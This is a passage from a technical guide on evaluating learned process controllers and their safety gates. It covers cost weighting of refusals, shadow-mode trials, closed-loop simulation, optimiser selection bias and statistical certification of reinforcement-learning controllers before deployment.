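A weight of 4 means accepting any action with less than a 20% chance of breaking the limit. Many operators would probably find 4 too low when it is stated as a risk. Medicine uses the same conversion. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, explain that treating patients above a 10% predicted risk implies that missing a case is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person. A weight of 99 corresponds to a 1% risk, and confirming a risk that low takes about 300 accepted actions, none of which breaks the limit.

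The weight given to an unsafe action relative to a refusal should reflect how much each mistake costs the plant. Suppose aeration for the affected period costs €500. Refusing a safe action forgoes a saving of 2.41%, or €12. An unsafe action saves 7.02%, or €35, but causes €85 of extra treatment and discharge charges, for a net loss of €50. The weight is 50/12, or about 4. If there is also a one-in-fifty chance that the breach leads to a €10,000 penalty, the expected loss rises by €200 and the weight rises to about 21. The rare, expensive consequence then accounts for most of the weight, and it is usually the one the plant can estimate least well.

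Some of the inputs have a published price. Denmark taxes the nitrogen, phosphorus and organic matter that treated wastewater releases into water, and the Danish Ministry of Taxation's *Beslutningspapir vedr. afgift på urenset spildevand fra overløb* (2025), a political agreement on sewer overflows, extends a similar tax to untreated overflow from 2027. An action that lets ammonium through therefore has a direct cost per kilogram. The wastewater tax does not cover nitrous oxide escaping into the air, so a plant that counted only its tax bill would give nitrous oxide far too little weight.

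Engineers who can't settle on one weight can compare gates over a range. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) averages regret over only the cost ratios that experts consider plausible. It also shows that plain accuracy amounts to a weight of 1, which few plant engineers would defend. The regret line makes the comparison easy for a gate with a fixed threshold. For weights from 2 to 8, the gate with reopening has or ties for the lowest regret at both plants.

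No weight is suitable for a limit that protects people, because even a weight of 1,000 would permit an unsafe acceptance in exchange for enough production. For such a limit, the engineer should first set the highest tolerable rate of unsafe acceptances, then choose the gate with the fewest needless refusals among those that do not exceed that rate.

### Costs missing from the measure

The replay's regret charges for needless refusals only, yet an operator has to deal with a refusal whether or not it was justified. Chow's rule, the classical result on abstaining, charges for every refusal. In the version given by *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the threshold depends on

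$$\frac{\text{cost of refusing}-\text{cost of being right}}{\text{cost of an error}-\text{cost of being right}}$$

A dearer refusal makes it sensible to accept more risk.

Adding this cost to the replay can eliminate the gate's advantage. By the inferred counts, the gate with reopening refuses 46 more actions than the support check, 41 at Avedøre and 5 at Agtrup. At a weight of 4, its advantage is 34 points, which disappears if handling a refusal costs more than 34/46, or about three quarters, of what a lost safe action costs. With the €12 saving above, that is about €9, or nine minutes of an operator's time at €60 an hour. An automatic fallback that needs no operator attention would avoid most of this cost.

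Regret also does not depend on the order of events. If 27 refusals are scattered rather than consecutive, the system must switch to the fallback and back 27 times instead of once, which adds valve wear and disturbances. Loss of trust is harder to quantify. Operators who see the gate block sensible actions may begin to override it, and the gate's own record would not include the unsafe acceptances that result. Safety margins have a drawback even when nothing is refused, as with the tightened temperature limit in the laser study.

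A flat cost of 1 per needless refusal is a simplification. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of refusing differ from case to case, which suits a plant better because the cost depends on what the fallback does next. On Rosenthal's distillation column, some refusals did no harm and others ended the run. Unsafe acceptances vary as much in severity, but a peak just over the limit counts the same as one at twice the limit.

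Costs that belong to a whole gate, such as maintaining a simulator, can go in as a fixed charge. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) describes the medical equivalent, a "test harm" that analysts subtract from a strategy's benefit. For the plant, a fuller measure would be

$$wU+R+hN_{\text{refused}}+sN_{\text{switches}}+K$$

where h is the handling cost of a refusal, s the cost of a switch and K the fixed cost of the gate over the period. An engineer can estimate h and s from shift logs and maintenance records. Even crude estimates are better than leaving them at zero.

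### When to improve the model instead of loosening the gate

Moving a threshold trades accepting wrong predictions against refusing correct ones. Reducing both mistakes requires a better trade-off curve. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real classifiers with an ideal one that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. They attribute the gap to noise in the outcomes, a model that is too weak, a score that ranks cases badly, too little data, and practical problems such as imperfect training or changed conditions.

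The same comparison helps diagnose a gate. In the BSM2 trials, 653 of the 840 approved actions were safe, and the segment test passed 731. Even a perfect ranking would have included 78 unsafe actions at that coverage, and the test let through 94. Its main fault was refusing too few actions, which a stricter margin on the forecasts might correct. On the plant data, the test refused too many. It accounted for 32 of the strict rule's 34 needless refusals, and unfamiliarity accounted for the other two, so loosening the support threshold could recover at most those two windows.

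Recalibrating the score wouldn't help much either. Converting a support score into a probability helps the engineer choose a threshold, but if the conversion keeps the cases in the same order, the possible thresholds still divide them in the same ways. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on images, rescaling the confidence scores made them match actual accuracy more closely but left the gap to the ideal largely unchanged. Larger networks narrowed the gap, as did ensembles, which changed the order of the cases. The gap widened when conditions shifted, for example when a cancer detector received images from a different hospital. These tests counted all errors equally, so the size of the gains may not carry over to a plant with a weight of 20.

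They also suggest training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes, as a check. If it predicts them better than the gate's own score does, the available data contain information that the gate isn't using, and a new score is worth building. Otherwise, the remedy is more likely to be a better surrogate, better sensors or different data.

Another year of data from the same operating habits may not be enough, because it would add many windows but few new contrasts. A few deliberate setpoint changes, small enough to be safe and made at different loads, could give the surrogate more information about cause and effect. Simethy and colleagues also propose combining learned dynamics with known process constraints, which would rule out some wrong forecasts without new data.

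Such work takes time and some production, so it should target the larger source of regret. At Avedøre, with a weight of 4, the strict rule has 39 points of regret, of which 12 come from unsafe acceptances and 27 from needless refusals by the segment test. A surrogate whose segmented forecasts raised half as many false alarms would reduce the total by 13.5 points without admitting another unsafe action. At Agtrup, the strict rule and reopening differ by two windows, so a longer replay would be more useful than changing either rule.

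## Shadow-mode evaluation and what it cannot show

In shadow mode, the learned system receives live plant data and produces forecasts, proposals and gate decisions, but the existing controller keeps running the plant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this stage after simulator tests and before a limited live trial. An engineer can also replay archived data through the same software. This is faster and can cover several years, but it doesn't test the live data connections.

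### Running the trial

1. Freeze the surrogate, the gate's thresholds, the limits and the scoring rules. If the surrogate keeps learning from new data, freeze the update rule and make sure each forecast uses only earlier measurements.
2. At each decision, store the inputs exactly as they arrived, the proposed action and its forecast, the gate's decision and scores, and the computing time.
3. Wait until the forecast period has passed. Then rerun the frozen surrogate from the stored inputs, this time with the actions the plant actually took, and compare the result with the measurements.
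4. Score the decisions in time order, and separately for each operating regime.
5. Continue until the log covers rare regimes such as storms, start-ups and sensor faults, or leave those regimes out of any claim.

Storing inputs as they arrived matters because archives contain information that nobody had at the time. A laboratory result for a 9:00 sample may reach the control room at 11:00. If a replay looks it up by sampling time, the model receives the result two hours before the control room did.

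Rare regimes need separate scores because an overall average hides failures in them. In a 30-day month, two five-hour storms account for 10 of the 720 hourly decisions. A surrogate could fail in all ten and still be right 98.6% of the time. The ten decisions also come from only two storms, so they are weak evidence of how the surrogate will perform in the next one.

Simethy and colleagues followed the main steps in their wastewater study. They split each plant's record in time order into training, calibration and evaluation blocks, and did not tune any thresholds on the evaluation block. They also recommend fixing the random seeds for training in advance. One version of their surrogate had an error between 9% lower and 17% higher than the opaque version's, depending on the seed, so picking the best run afterwards would have been misleading.

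The score should also count failed forecasts. With one seed at Agtrup, the opaque surrogate gave no finite forecast in 5 of 10 test windows. The evaluation skipped those windows, and Simethy and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the surrogate look better because the skipped windows were the harder ones.

A clean trial shows that the software can handle the plant's real data, including gaps and late readings. It also measures the forecast error and refusal rate under present operation, and shows whether decisions arrive in time. The laser controller of Halilovic and colleagues was tested on a simulated laser that waited for each decision. In a shadow trial it would have failed the timing check, because it took an average of 41 milliseconds per decision and the process has a control step of 0.125 milliseconds, about 330 times shorter.

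The refusal rate measured in shadow mode may differ from the rate in live operation because the gate's decisions don't affect its later inputs. In shadow mode, a refusal doesn't switch the plant to the fallback controller, and an acceptance doesn't change the plant's state.

### Outcomes of actions nobody took

The replay at Avedøre and Agtrup relied on recorded outcomes, which exist only for controls that the plants applied, so it could evaluate only those controls. Simethy and colleagues don't spell this out, but they say that their plant evidence supports screening and decision support and does not show a benefit in closed loop.

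An unsafe acceptance in the replay was a period of past operation that the gate would have approved and that ended over the limit. When the segment test stopped 14 unsafe actions at Avedøre, it flagged 14 periods that ended over the limit, and nobody knows how many of those outcomes a refusal would have prevented. If a storm caused a nitrous oxide peak, different aeration might have made no difference, or the fallback might have made the peak worse. The count may also omit some peaks, because about 43% of Avedøre's readings are missing.

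The actions that the gate reopened at Agtrup were unusual compared with the calibration set, but the plant had already carried them out. The replay contained no new energy-saving settings of the kind an optimiser might propose. The evidence on such settings comes from the BSM2 simulator, where the surrogate approved 15 of 17 unsafe low-oxygen scenarios.

The model's own forecast is an unreliable substitute for the missing outcome. Wu, Cao and Cao (2025) used it in *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes*, working with recordings of 16 batches from a cigarette factory, where a rotating drum treats tobacco with steam and water. At each step, their controller read the recorded state, recommended an action within about 10% of the recorded one, and used its own model to predict the next state. It then discarded the prediction and went to the next recorded state.

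The measure of quality was the process capability index, the distance from the average to the nearer specification limit divided by three standard deviations. The predicted values had a better index than the recorded ones for moisture and both temperatures.

Comparing the capability index of a model's forecasts with that of the measured process favours the model even if its advice does nothing. Suppose moisture varies around its target with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the limits are 0.6 points either side. The index is the distance from target to limit divided by three standard deviations, so it is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. If random variation that no model can predict has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best possible forecasts have a standard deviation of only 0.4, because 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5². Their index is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, although the control is unchanged.

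Tobacco takes five to eight minutes to pass through the drum, but returning to the recorded state at every step also stops errors from building up over that time. As printed, the optimisation sets the moisture of the incoming tobacco, which the controller can't change. The study shows that the software produces plausible advice from real data, but the gain in quality is only predicted.

*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) proves that a procedure that counts predictions as measurements can certify the wrong option with probability one, without running any real tests.

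### Accurate forecasts with the wrong response

Scoring only the actions the plant took might seem to solve the problem, but a surrogate can forecast those perfectly and still be useless for control. Let x be the deviation of a temperature from its target, and u a change in heating. Suppose the true process is x + 0.5u at the next step, and the present controller always applies u = −0.8x. The deviation then shrinks to 0.6x. The table compares three models that forecast this exactly:

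| Model of the next deviation | Forecast under the present controller | Heating change it suggests | Actual next deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 0.5u (correct) | 0.6x | −2x | 0 |
| 0.6x (heating has no effect) | 0.6x | none | x |
| 0.2x − 0.5u (wrong sign) | 0.6x | 0.4x | 1.2x |

All three models have zero error in shadow mode. Once in control, the model with the wrong sign makes the deviation grow by 20% per step, or about sixfold in ten steps. Real operation is less regular than this example, so the data usually contain some information about the effect of heating, but it may be too little to tell the models apart.

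*Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control* (Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in simulated houses with heat pumps. Given data from 21 days of ordinary operation, Chronos-2, a general forecasting model that needs no training on the particular house, forecast the room temperature accurately. But its forecast barely changed when the researchers shifted the planned temperature of the heating water by 6 K. A linear model fitted to the same 21 days recovered a significant part of the effect.

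To measure this, they simulate each house several times from the same state, with the same weather but different heating plans. Let Δy be the difference between one run's room temperature and the average over the runs, and Δŷ the same difference in the model's forecasts. The response gain is

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\sum \Delta\hat y\,\Delta y}{\sum(\Delta y)^2}$$

A gain of 1 means the forecast responds by the right amount, and a gain of 0 means it shows no matching response. The wrong-sign model in the table has a one-step gain of −1. Giving Chronos-2 a longer history of ordinary operation reduced its forecast error but did not raise its gain.

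Calculating the gain requires outcomes under several plans from the same starting point, which shadow mode cannot provide. Amria and colleagues faced this limitation with 131 days of data from a real house in Trondheim. They could check whether the forecast changed when they changed the plan, but not whether it changed correctly.

A low gain doesn't always lead to poor control. In a separate test on 17 simulated houses, Chronos-2 started from ordinary operating data. With a two-day history, its combined penalty for energy use and discomfort was 224, against 365 for the linear model. With a five-day history, Chronos-2 did worse, at 317 against 179. Amria and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the controller's own varied actions entered the history and supplied the missing information. If they are right, shadow mode can also underrate a model, because the model's proposed actions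 never reach the plant and so never appear in the plant's data.

Other studies have found that better forecasts can lead to worse control. In *Structured Residual Dynamics Augmented Predictive Control for Indirect Drone-Ball Manipulation* (2026), a neural network made better offline predictions than a more structured model but tracked targets less well on real hardware. In *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026), training a learned predictor for longer made it worse at controlling a synthetic system. The proposed cause is that the predictor did not adequately follow a hidden change in how strongly the system responded to its input.

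Forecast errors also tend to look small under feedback control. In 10,000 simulated trials, *Indirect data-driven predictive control and the state-space predictor* (2026) found that every predictor had lower errors on data collected with feedback than without it. But the more accurate predictors generally gave better control, so a large forecast error in shadow mode is still a good reason to stop.

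### A laser surrogate that passed offline and failed in control

The new controller also takes the plant to different states from those recorded under the old one. *Beyond Constant Parameters* (2025) calls this mismatch inevitable when one controller generates the training data and another uses the resulting model. If operators keep a column well inside its purity limits, a controller that saves energy by running close to those limits will spend most of its time in states with little recorded data.

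The July 2026 laser study by Halilovic and colleagues shows how much damage this can do. The controller adjusts the laser's power to keep the steel's peak temperature between 760 and 800 K. Its two surrogates were each trained on 320 simulations and differed only in their training paths. One surrogate's paths were all smooth, while some of the other's had many corners.

The offline test used a diagonal path that neither surrogate had seen. The laser followed random power patterns, and both surrogates forecast the same simulated runs, five steps at a time. Each then served as the controller's model for 320 steps. The last column of the table adds a safety margin of 13 K to the upper limit:

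| | Smooth paths | Paths with corners | Paths with corners, 13 K margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline error, diagonal path | 13.0 K | 14.2 K | 14.2 K |
| Largest offline error, diagonal path | 79.9 K | 71.2 K | 71.2 K |
| Closed-loop excess over 800 K, diagonal path | 51.1 K | 1.4 K | 0 |
| Steps over 800 K, diagonal path | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of steps below 760 K, diagonal path | 19% | 36% | 37% |
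| Closed-loop excess, familiar vertical path | 0 | 5.8 K | 0 |
| Closed-loop excess, familiar spiral path | 0 | 2.7 K | 0 |

Anyone choosing by average offline error would have picked the surrogate trained on smooth paths. It was slightly more accurate on the diagonal path and clearly more accurate on the two familiar paths, with errors of 3.7 and 4.9 K against 5.9 and 8.8 K. But when the controller used this surrogate, the plate reached 851.1 K.

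The violation came from the 91 K forecast error at the sharp reversal described earlier. The laser turned back over metal it had just heated, and the controller didn't cut the power in time. The offline test rarely included this situation because it used random power patterns, which seldom had the plate near 800 K at a corner.

The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 91 K to 1.4 K, but the first figure is a forecast error and the second is a limit violation. Training on corners cut the limit violation from 51.1 to 1.4 K and the largest closed-loop forecast error from 91.1 to 37.7 K. The remaining forecast errors were mostly overestimates, which explains why the plate spent more time below 760 K.

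Offline scores were misleading for other design choices too. Lengthening the forecast from three steps to ten halved the offline error on the diagonal path, from 20.2 to 9.8 K. During control, the excess over the limit was 3.6 K with three steps, zero with five, 7.1 K with seven and zero with ten. A surrogate that forecast one step at a time had far larger errors but never broke the upper limit. It overestimated the temperature so much that the plate was below the lower limit for 64% of the steps on the diagonal path.

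### The 13 K margin

With the surrogate trained on corners, the temperature still briefly exceeded the limit on all three paths, so Halilovic and colleagues constrained the controller to stay below 787 K. They chose the margin from 25,280 windows of simulated data held out of training. For each window, they recorded how far the one-step forecast was below the true temperature, counting forecasts that were too high as zero. The 95th percentile was 13.2 K, which they rounded down to 13 K. Counting errors in both directions would have given 18.5 K, nearly half of the 40 K temperature window.

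With the 13 K margin, the highest temperatures were 796.3 K on the vertical path, 799.5 K on the spiral and 791.8 K on the diagonal. The spiral run used 12.5 K of the margin, leaving only 0.5 K.

The margin's drawbacks were small. Average laser power fell by at most 0.06 W from about 14 W, and the share of time below 760 K rose by at most one percentage point. The main side effect was on the diagonal path, where the average step-to-step change in power rose from 0.58 to 0.79 W.

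Halilovic and colleagues state that the margin carries no formal guarantee and isn't designed for unfamiliar paths. They set it using overlapping windows held out at random, so many held-out windows share most of their steps with training windows. This split treats neighbouring windows as exchangeable and probably makes the errors look smaller than they would on a new run. Holding out whole simulations would have avoided this.

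All these tests ran in the same simulation that produced the training data. The study is therefore strong evidence that controllers with similar offline scores can be very different, but weak evidence that 13 K would protect a real machine.

### Selection by an optimiser

The more actions an optimiser compares, the more it tends to pick ones whose benefits the surrogate overestimates. Suppose 100 settings would each save exactly 2% of the energy, and the surrogate's forecasts have independent random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The highest forecast saving will be about 4.5% on average, because picking the highest forecast favours settings with large positive errors. With ten settings, it would be about 3.5%.

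Ma and Zhao put a general limit on this effect. If the errors average zero and have no unusually heavy tails, the expected overestimate for the chosen option among N is at most

$$2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$$

where σ measures the size of the errors. They also construct cases in which the overestimate does grow at this rate. For N = 100 and σ = 1 point, the bound is 4.3 points. The heat-pump controller compared about 95 plans every 15 minutes, though similar plans share much of their error, which reduces the effect.

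Testing a surrogate on random actions can greatly understate how often an optimiser that relies on it will fail. If the surrogate badly overrates 1% of actions, random testing finds a failure rate of about 1%. But if the optimiser chooses from 100 independently drawn actions, at least one of them will be overrated 63% of the time. If overrated actions always look best, the optimiser will choose one and fail in 63% of its decisions.

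Selecting the candidate a model rates highest can raise or lower its error rate, depending on whether its errors fall on the candidates that look best. In one test, Ma and Zhao fitted the same type of linear model twice. The two fits overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates by more than the tolerance. When each had to pick the best of 1,000 candidates, one fit never chose an overrated candidate and the other always did. Some other models had error rates of up to 33% on random candidates but became safer as the number of candidates grew.

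The proposed remedy is to audit the selected options. The engineer draws a fresh pool of candidates, lets the surrogate choose one, measures its true result, and repeats this many times. About 300 rounds without a failure support a failure rate of 1% or less, with 95% confidence. In the reported experiments, a conformal lower bound calibrated on 120 random candidates had a nominal failure rate of 20%, but it failed for up to 99% of the selected candidates. An audit of selected candidates with the same number of measurements kept failures to at most 15%. The result applies only to the fitted model that was audited, so retraining requires a new audit.

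These experiments involved choosing neural network designs and settings for machine-learning models, not operating a plant, where one choice affects the next. Still, the idea applies to a gate. An engineer can start a mechanistic simulator from states recorded in shadow mode, let the optimiser and gate choose an action, and count how often the accepted action breaks a limit. Recorded operation can't replace this test, because people chose the recorded actions without the surrogate's forecasts.

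### Feedback, delay and stability

Shadow mode can record a delay without showing its effect. Suppose a controller tries to cancel the whole deviation at each step. If its action takes effect at once, a deviation of 1 is gone by the next step, but if the action always arrives one step late, the deviation runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeats indefinitely. The shadow log would contain sensible advice at every step in both cases.

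Instability can also come from the model. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) studies models that are too simple for the system they describe. Their forecasts are biased in a way that more data can't fix, and in some cases the bias prevents a controller designed from the model from stabilising the real system. Models trained to forecast several steps directly were more likely to give a stable controller than models that forecast one step and fed the result back in. In shadow mode, either kind might look acceptable, because the existing controller keeps the plant stable whatever the model predicts.

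Chatter between the learned model and the fallback is another blind spot, because in shadow mode no switch takes place.

### Estimating a new policy from old decisions

Some of the missing evidence can come from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new decision rule would have performed from decisions made under an old one. The basic method gives more weight to records in which the old rule happened to do what the new one would have done:

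$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid x_i)}\,c_i$$

Here c_i is the cost that followed action a_i in conditions x_i, and π is the probability that each rule would choose that action in those conditions. Suppose operators used a low oxygen setpoint in 20% of comparable hours, and the new rule would always use it. Each low-oxygen hour gets a weight of 5, and every other hour gets a weight of zero.

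Estimating a new rule's results from the old rule's logs requires overlap, meaning that in the same conditions the old rule sometimes chose each action the new rule might choose. *DOLCE* (2025) explains that where overlap fails, the data contain no information about the result, and that common repairs such as dropping extreme weights usually change which cases the estimate covers. An ordinary plant controller always gives the same output for the same input, so overlap may be missing almost everywhere. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators fail drastically in that situation. Its own repair relies on randomness in what users click, which has no obvious counterpart in a distillation column.

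The problem is much worse for sequences of decisions, because the weights multiply. If operators chose the low setpoint independently 20% of the time, only about one in ten million ten-decision runs would use it throughout, and that run would have a weight of nearly ten million. The method also assumes that the engineer knows the operators' probabilities and everything that influenced their choices, and that the plant hasn't changed since. It is most useful for single decisions whose effects end before the next one, such as choosing a recipe for a batch.

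### Simulating the whole loop

A closed-loop simulation can test actions that nobody took, along with delays, switching and stability. It should include the complete system: the optimiser, gate, fallback controller, sensor noise and real computing times. Its runs should start from a wide range of states from the shadow log, including rare regimes.

The simulator must be independent of the surrogate, or the test will repeat the surrogate's mistakes. A mechanistic simulator is better because it builds in conservation of mass and energy, but it can still have the wrong reaction rates or valve behaviour. Agreement with past plant data doesn't prove it accurate, because the present controller may mask the simulator's errors too. Running the tests with several plausible values for the uncertain parameters shows whether the result depends on one particular choice of values. However, *Survey and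 Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) finds a persistent gap between success in simulation and use in industry.

### Small deliberate test moves

The most direct way to learn how the plant responds is to vary its input. In the heating example, the present controller could randomly add +0.2 or −0.2 to its output at each step. The three models would then give different forecasts, and the measurements would show which one was right. If random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 225 such changes would estimate the heating effect of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1. Doubling the size of the changes would reduce the number needed to about 56.

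Amria and colleagues varied the heating water temperature with amplitudes of 1.5, 6 and 24 K, holding each value for one to six hours. The response gain of Chronos-2 rose with the amplitude and the length of the history, but came close to 1 only with 24 K moves and 21 days of history, which few households would tolerate. Further training on test moves from other simulated houses reduced the testing needed in a new house but didn't eliminate it.

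Random moves also provide the overlap that off-policy evaluation requires, as long as the software records each move's probability. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that choosing all actions with equal probability is the best design when nothing is known about the policy being evaluated or the outcomes. A plant can't do that across its full range of setpoints, but an engineer usually knows which settings are safe and which the new controller is likely to use, and can randomise among those.

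Such moves change the plant, so they go beyond shadow mode and need the operators' agreement, a ready fallback and enough distance from every limit. They also show only the local response. A 0.2 mg/L change in an oxygen setpoint can show whether less air raises or lowers ammonium under those conditions, but not the oxygen level at which nitrous oxide starts to rise steeply.

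## Certifying a whole controller before it is switched on

The gates described so far check one forecast or one action at a time. Before they come into use, someone has to decide whether to connect a newly trained controller to the plant. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical procedure for making that decision about controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which improve by trial and error in a simulator. The procedure has three possible results: deploy the controller, reject it, or abstain and leave the plant to a PID or MPC fallback.

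### The deployment contract

The engineer first writes a deployment contract, which fixes four things:

1. the operating conditions the controller must handle, and how common each one is
2. the highest acceptable failure rate, 5% in the study
3. the error level of the certificate, 10% in the study
4. the fallback controller

Normal operation makes up 70% of the study's contract. The other 30% is stressed operation, for example with sensor noise, delays or drift. A simulator runs the controller in a scenario x and scores the run:

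$$f(x)=1-\Big(0.5\,v+0.3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}+0.2\,\frac{t_{\text{rec}}}{H}\Big)$$

Here v is the rate of limit violations, CVaR measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are, t_rec is the recovery time and H is the length of the run. A run fails if it scores below 0.8, and a controller counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the contract's scenarios.

These weights are lenient. Suppose v is the share of time outside the limits, and a controller spends 48 minutes of an eight-hour run outside them, so v = 0.1. With a CVaR of 0.2 and a recovery time of 20% of the run, it scores 1 − (0.05 + 0.06 + 0.04) = 0.85 and passes. That much time outside the limits may be acceptable for paper moisture but not for reactor pressure, so a plant should count any breach of a safety limit as a failure.

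### Searching for the failure boundary

Random tests spend most of their runs on conditions where the controller clearly works or clearly fails. Jang and colleagues look for the boundary between the two. They fit a Gaussian process to the scores so far, which gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ for every untested scenario. The next run uses the scenario with the highest value of

$$a(x)=-|\mu(x)-0.8|+2\,\sigma(x)+\gamma\,w(x)$$

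after rescaling the first two terms. The formula favours scenarios with a predicted score near 0.8, high uncertainty and a large weight w, which measures how common the conditions are under the contract. The factor γ rises from 0.5 towards 2 during the search.

The search needed 152 simulated runs per controller, 18% fewer than the 185 needed by its closest competitor, a standard boundary search without the contract weight. Two other methods needed 280 and 320. The weight may make the search neglect rare conditions such as a storm, because late in the search the term γw can approach 10, while the uncertainty term can't exceed 2.

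Because the search targets failures, its runs don't show how often the controller would fail in ordinary use. Jang and colleagues therefore keep three sets of data separate. The search runs supply summary features, such as tail risk and recovery time. A neural network called the certifier, trained on 200 controllers, converts those features into a predicted risk p̂. Calibration uses 500 other controllers, each labelled safe or unsafe using fresh scenarios drawn from the contract.

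### Results on two simulated plants

The tests used a proprietary simulator of a paper machine, with 18 sensors and 3 actuators, and the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, with 21 disturbances and 48-hour runs. The table averages the two. An unsafe deployment is a deployed controller that fails the contract:

| Method | Unsafe share of deployed controllers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method | 29.4% | 97.2% |
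| PID | 22.3% | 94.1% |
| Robust MPC | 11.2% | 71.4% |
| Gate based on ensemble disagreement | 8.6% | 79.8% |
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% |

Coverage here includes rejections as well as deployments, so 88.6% is not the share of controllers deployed, which the paper doesn't report.

The table makes the lead of Jang and colleagues' method look larger than it is, because the main comparison leaves out the best competitor, the standard boundary search with a gate. When they set every method to 85% coverage, their method's unsafe deployment rate was 4.8% and the competitor's was 7.2%. On the public benchmark alone, their method's rate was 5.1%, so the average is below 5% only because of the paper machine, whose simulator outsiders can't check.

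The study also uses robust MPC as its fallback, with limits tightened by 15%. If the tightened version does no better than the 11.2% in the table, abstaining switches the plant to a controller that is more likely to fail the contract than a certified one.

When conditions differed from the contract by 10%, unsafe deployments rose to 7.2%, and at 30% they reached 19.4%. Repeated recalibration lowered the 19.4% to 9.2%. To recalibrate, a plant would have to know its new conditions and relabel the calibration controllers under them. Moving a certifier from one process to the other resulted in 12% to 15% unsafe deployments, so each process needs its own certifier.

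### What the 10% guarantee covers

The proof limits the chance that the procedure deploys a controller and the controller is unsafe, which Khosravi and Huo call marginal risk. The 4.4% is a conditional rate, measured in tests among deployed controllers only, and the proof doesn't guarantee it. If the procedure deployed a fifth of all controllers, half of those could be unsafe without exceeding the 10% bound.

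The proof also falls short of the contract as printed, which requires at most a 10% chance that a controller is deployed and then fails in a random scenario. The proof instead shows that there is at most a 10% chance of deploying a controller whose failure rate exceeds 5%. Such a controller might fail every time, and a safe one, with a failure rate within the limit, can still fail up to 5% of the time. The proof therefore guarantees only that the chance of deploying a controller and seeing it fail is at most 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5%.

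### A rule that works almost like a switch

For each calibration controller, let y be 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The calibration score is

$$s=\max(0,\;y-\hat p)$$

The margin q is the conformal quantile of these scores. With 500 controllers and an error level of 10%, 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so q is the 451st smallest score, which is also the 50th largest. The decision for a new controller is then:

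- deploy if p̂ + q ≤ 0.05
- reject if p̂ > 0.05
- abstain otherwise

Every safe controller scores 0, and every unsafe one scores 1 − p̂. The margin therefore depends mainly on whether the calibration set has at least 50 unsafe controllers:

| Calibration set | Margin q | Effect on new controllers |
|---|---|---|
| 49 or fewer unsafe | 0 | Deploys all with p̂ ≤ 0.05 and never abstains |
| 50 or more unsafe, at most 49 of them with p̂ below 0.95 | 0 to 0.05 | Deploys those with p̂ ≤ 0.05 − q |
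| 50 or more unsafe with p̂ below 0.95 | above 0.05 | Deploys none |

With 49 unsafe controllers in the pool, the bound would hold even if the certifier gave every controller a risk of 0. The procedure would deploy them all, and about 10% would be unsafe. The bound would hold because few enough controllers in the pool are unsafe, so it would not be evidence that the certifier works.

A certifier can separate safe controllers from unsafe ones perfectly and still block every controller. For example, if 60 calibration controllers are unsafe, it might give every safe controller a risk of 0.01, 50 of the unsafe ones 0.90 and the other ten 0.99. The 50th largest score is then 0.10, so the procedure deploys nothing. The paper doesn't report how many calibration controllers were unsafe. If the share was similar to PPO's 29.4%, about 147 were unsafe, and at least 98 of those needed a predicted risk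 of 0.95 or more before the procedure could deploy anything.

This happens because the score compares a risk with a yes-or-no label. If p̂ is meant to be a failure rate, a certifier that correctly predicts a 10% rate for an unsafe controller still gets a score of 0.9, nearly the worst possible. A better score would be max(0, p̃ − p̂), where p̃ is the failure rate measured in the contract scenarios. The same proof then works, because deploying an unsafe controller still requires a score above q. If the certifier underestimated the rate by more than 2 percentage points in fewer than a tenth of cases, q would be at most 0.02, and the procedure could deploy any controller with a predicted rate of up to 3%.

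### One real controller and 500 generated ones

The guarantee requires the new controller to be exchangeable with the calibration controllers. Jang and colleagues generated these controllers from 18 combinations of training settings, each run with 28 random seeds, and call the result a practical approximation to an exchangeable pool. Controllers trained with the same settings may well share the same faults, so the pool could contain much less information than 500 independent cases.

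The controller installed in a real plant is also selected differently from the calibration controllers. Engineers tune it, compare it with alternatives and choose the best, which can favour faulty candidates just as an optimiser can favour overrated actions. A few unsafe controllers that run too close to a limit may also be the cheapest to run, and so the most likely to be chosen. To restore exchangeability, engineers would have to select each calibration controller through its own complete tuning campaign, and few plants could run 500 of these.

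Testing the finished controller directly avoids the problem. An engineer who can simulate the contract's scenarios can run 500 of them with the controller that will be used. If no more than 16 runs fail, the failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, and no pool or certifier is needed. The certifier reduces the work per candidate from 500 runs to 152, but labelling 500 calibration controllers with 500 runs each takes 250,000 runs. The certifier would therefore reduce the total number of runs only after about 700 new controllers.

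Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, tested a single controller this way. Their neural network imitates an MPC on a simulated stirred-tank reactor and takes 0.06 milliseconds per decision, compared with 193 for the MPC. They chose the best of eight trained networks using separate trajectories, then ran it 150,000 times from new starting conditions. It never broke a temperature or concentration limit. This gives 99.9999% confidence that the chance of a violation in a new run is at most 1 in 10,000.

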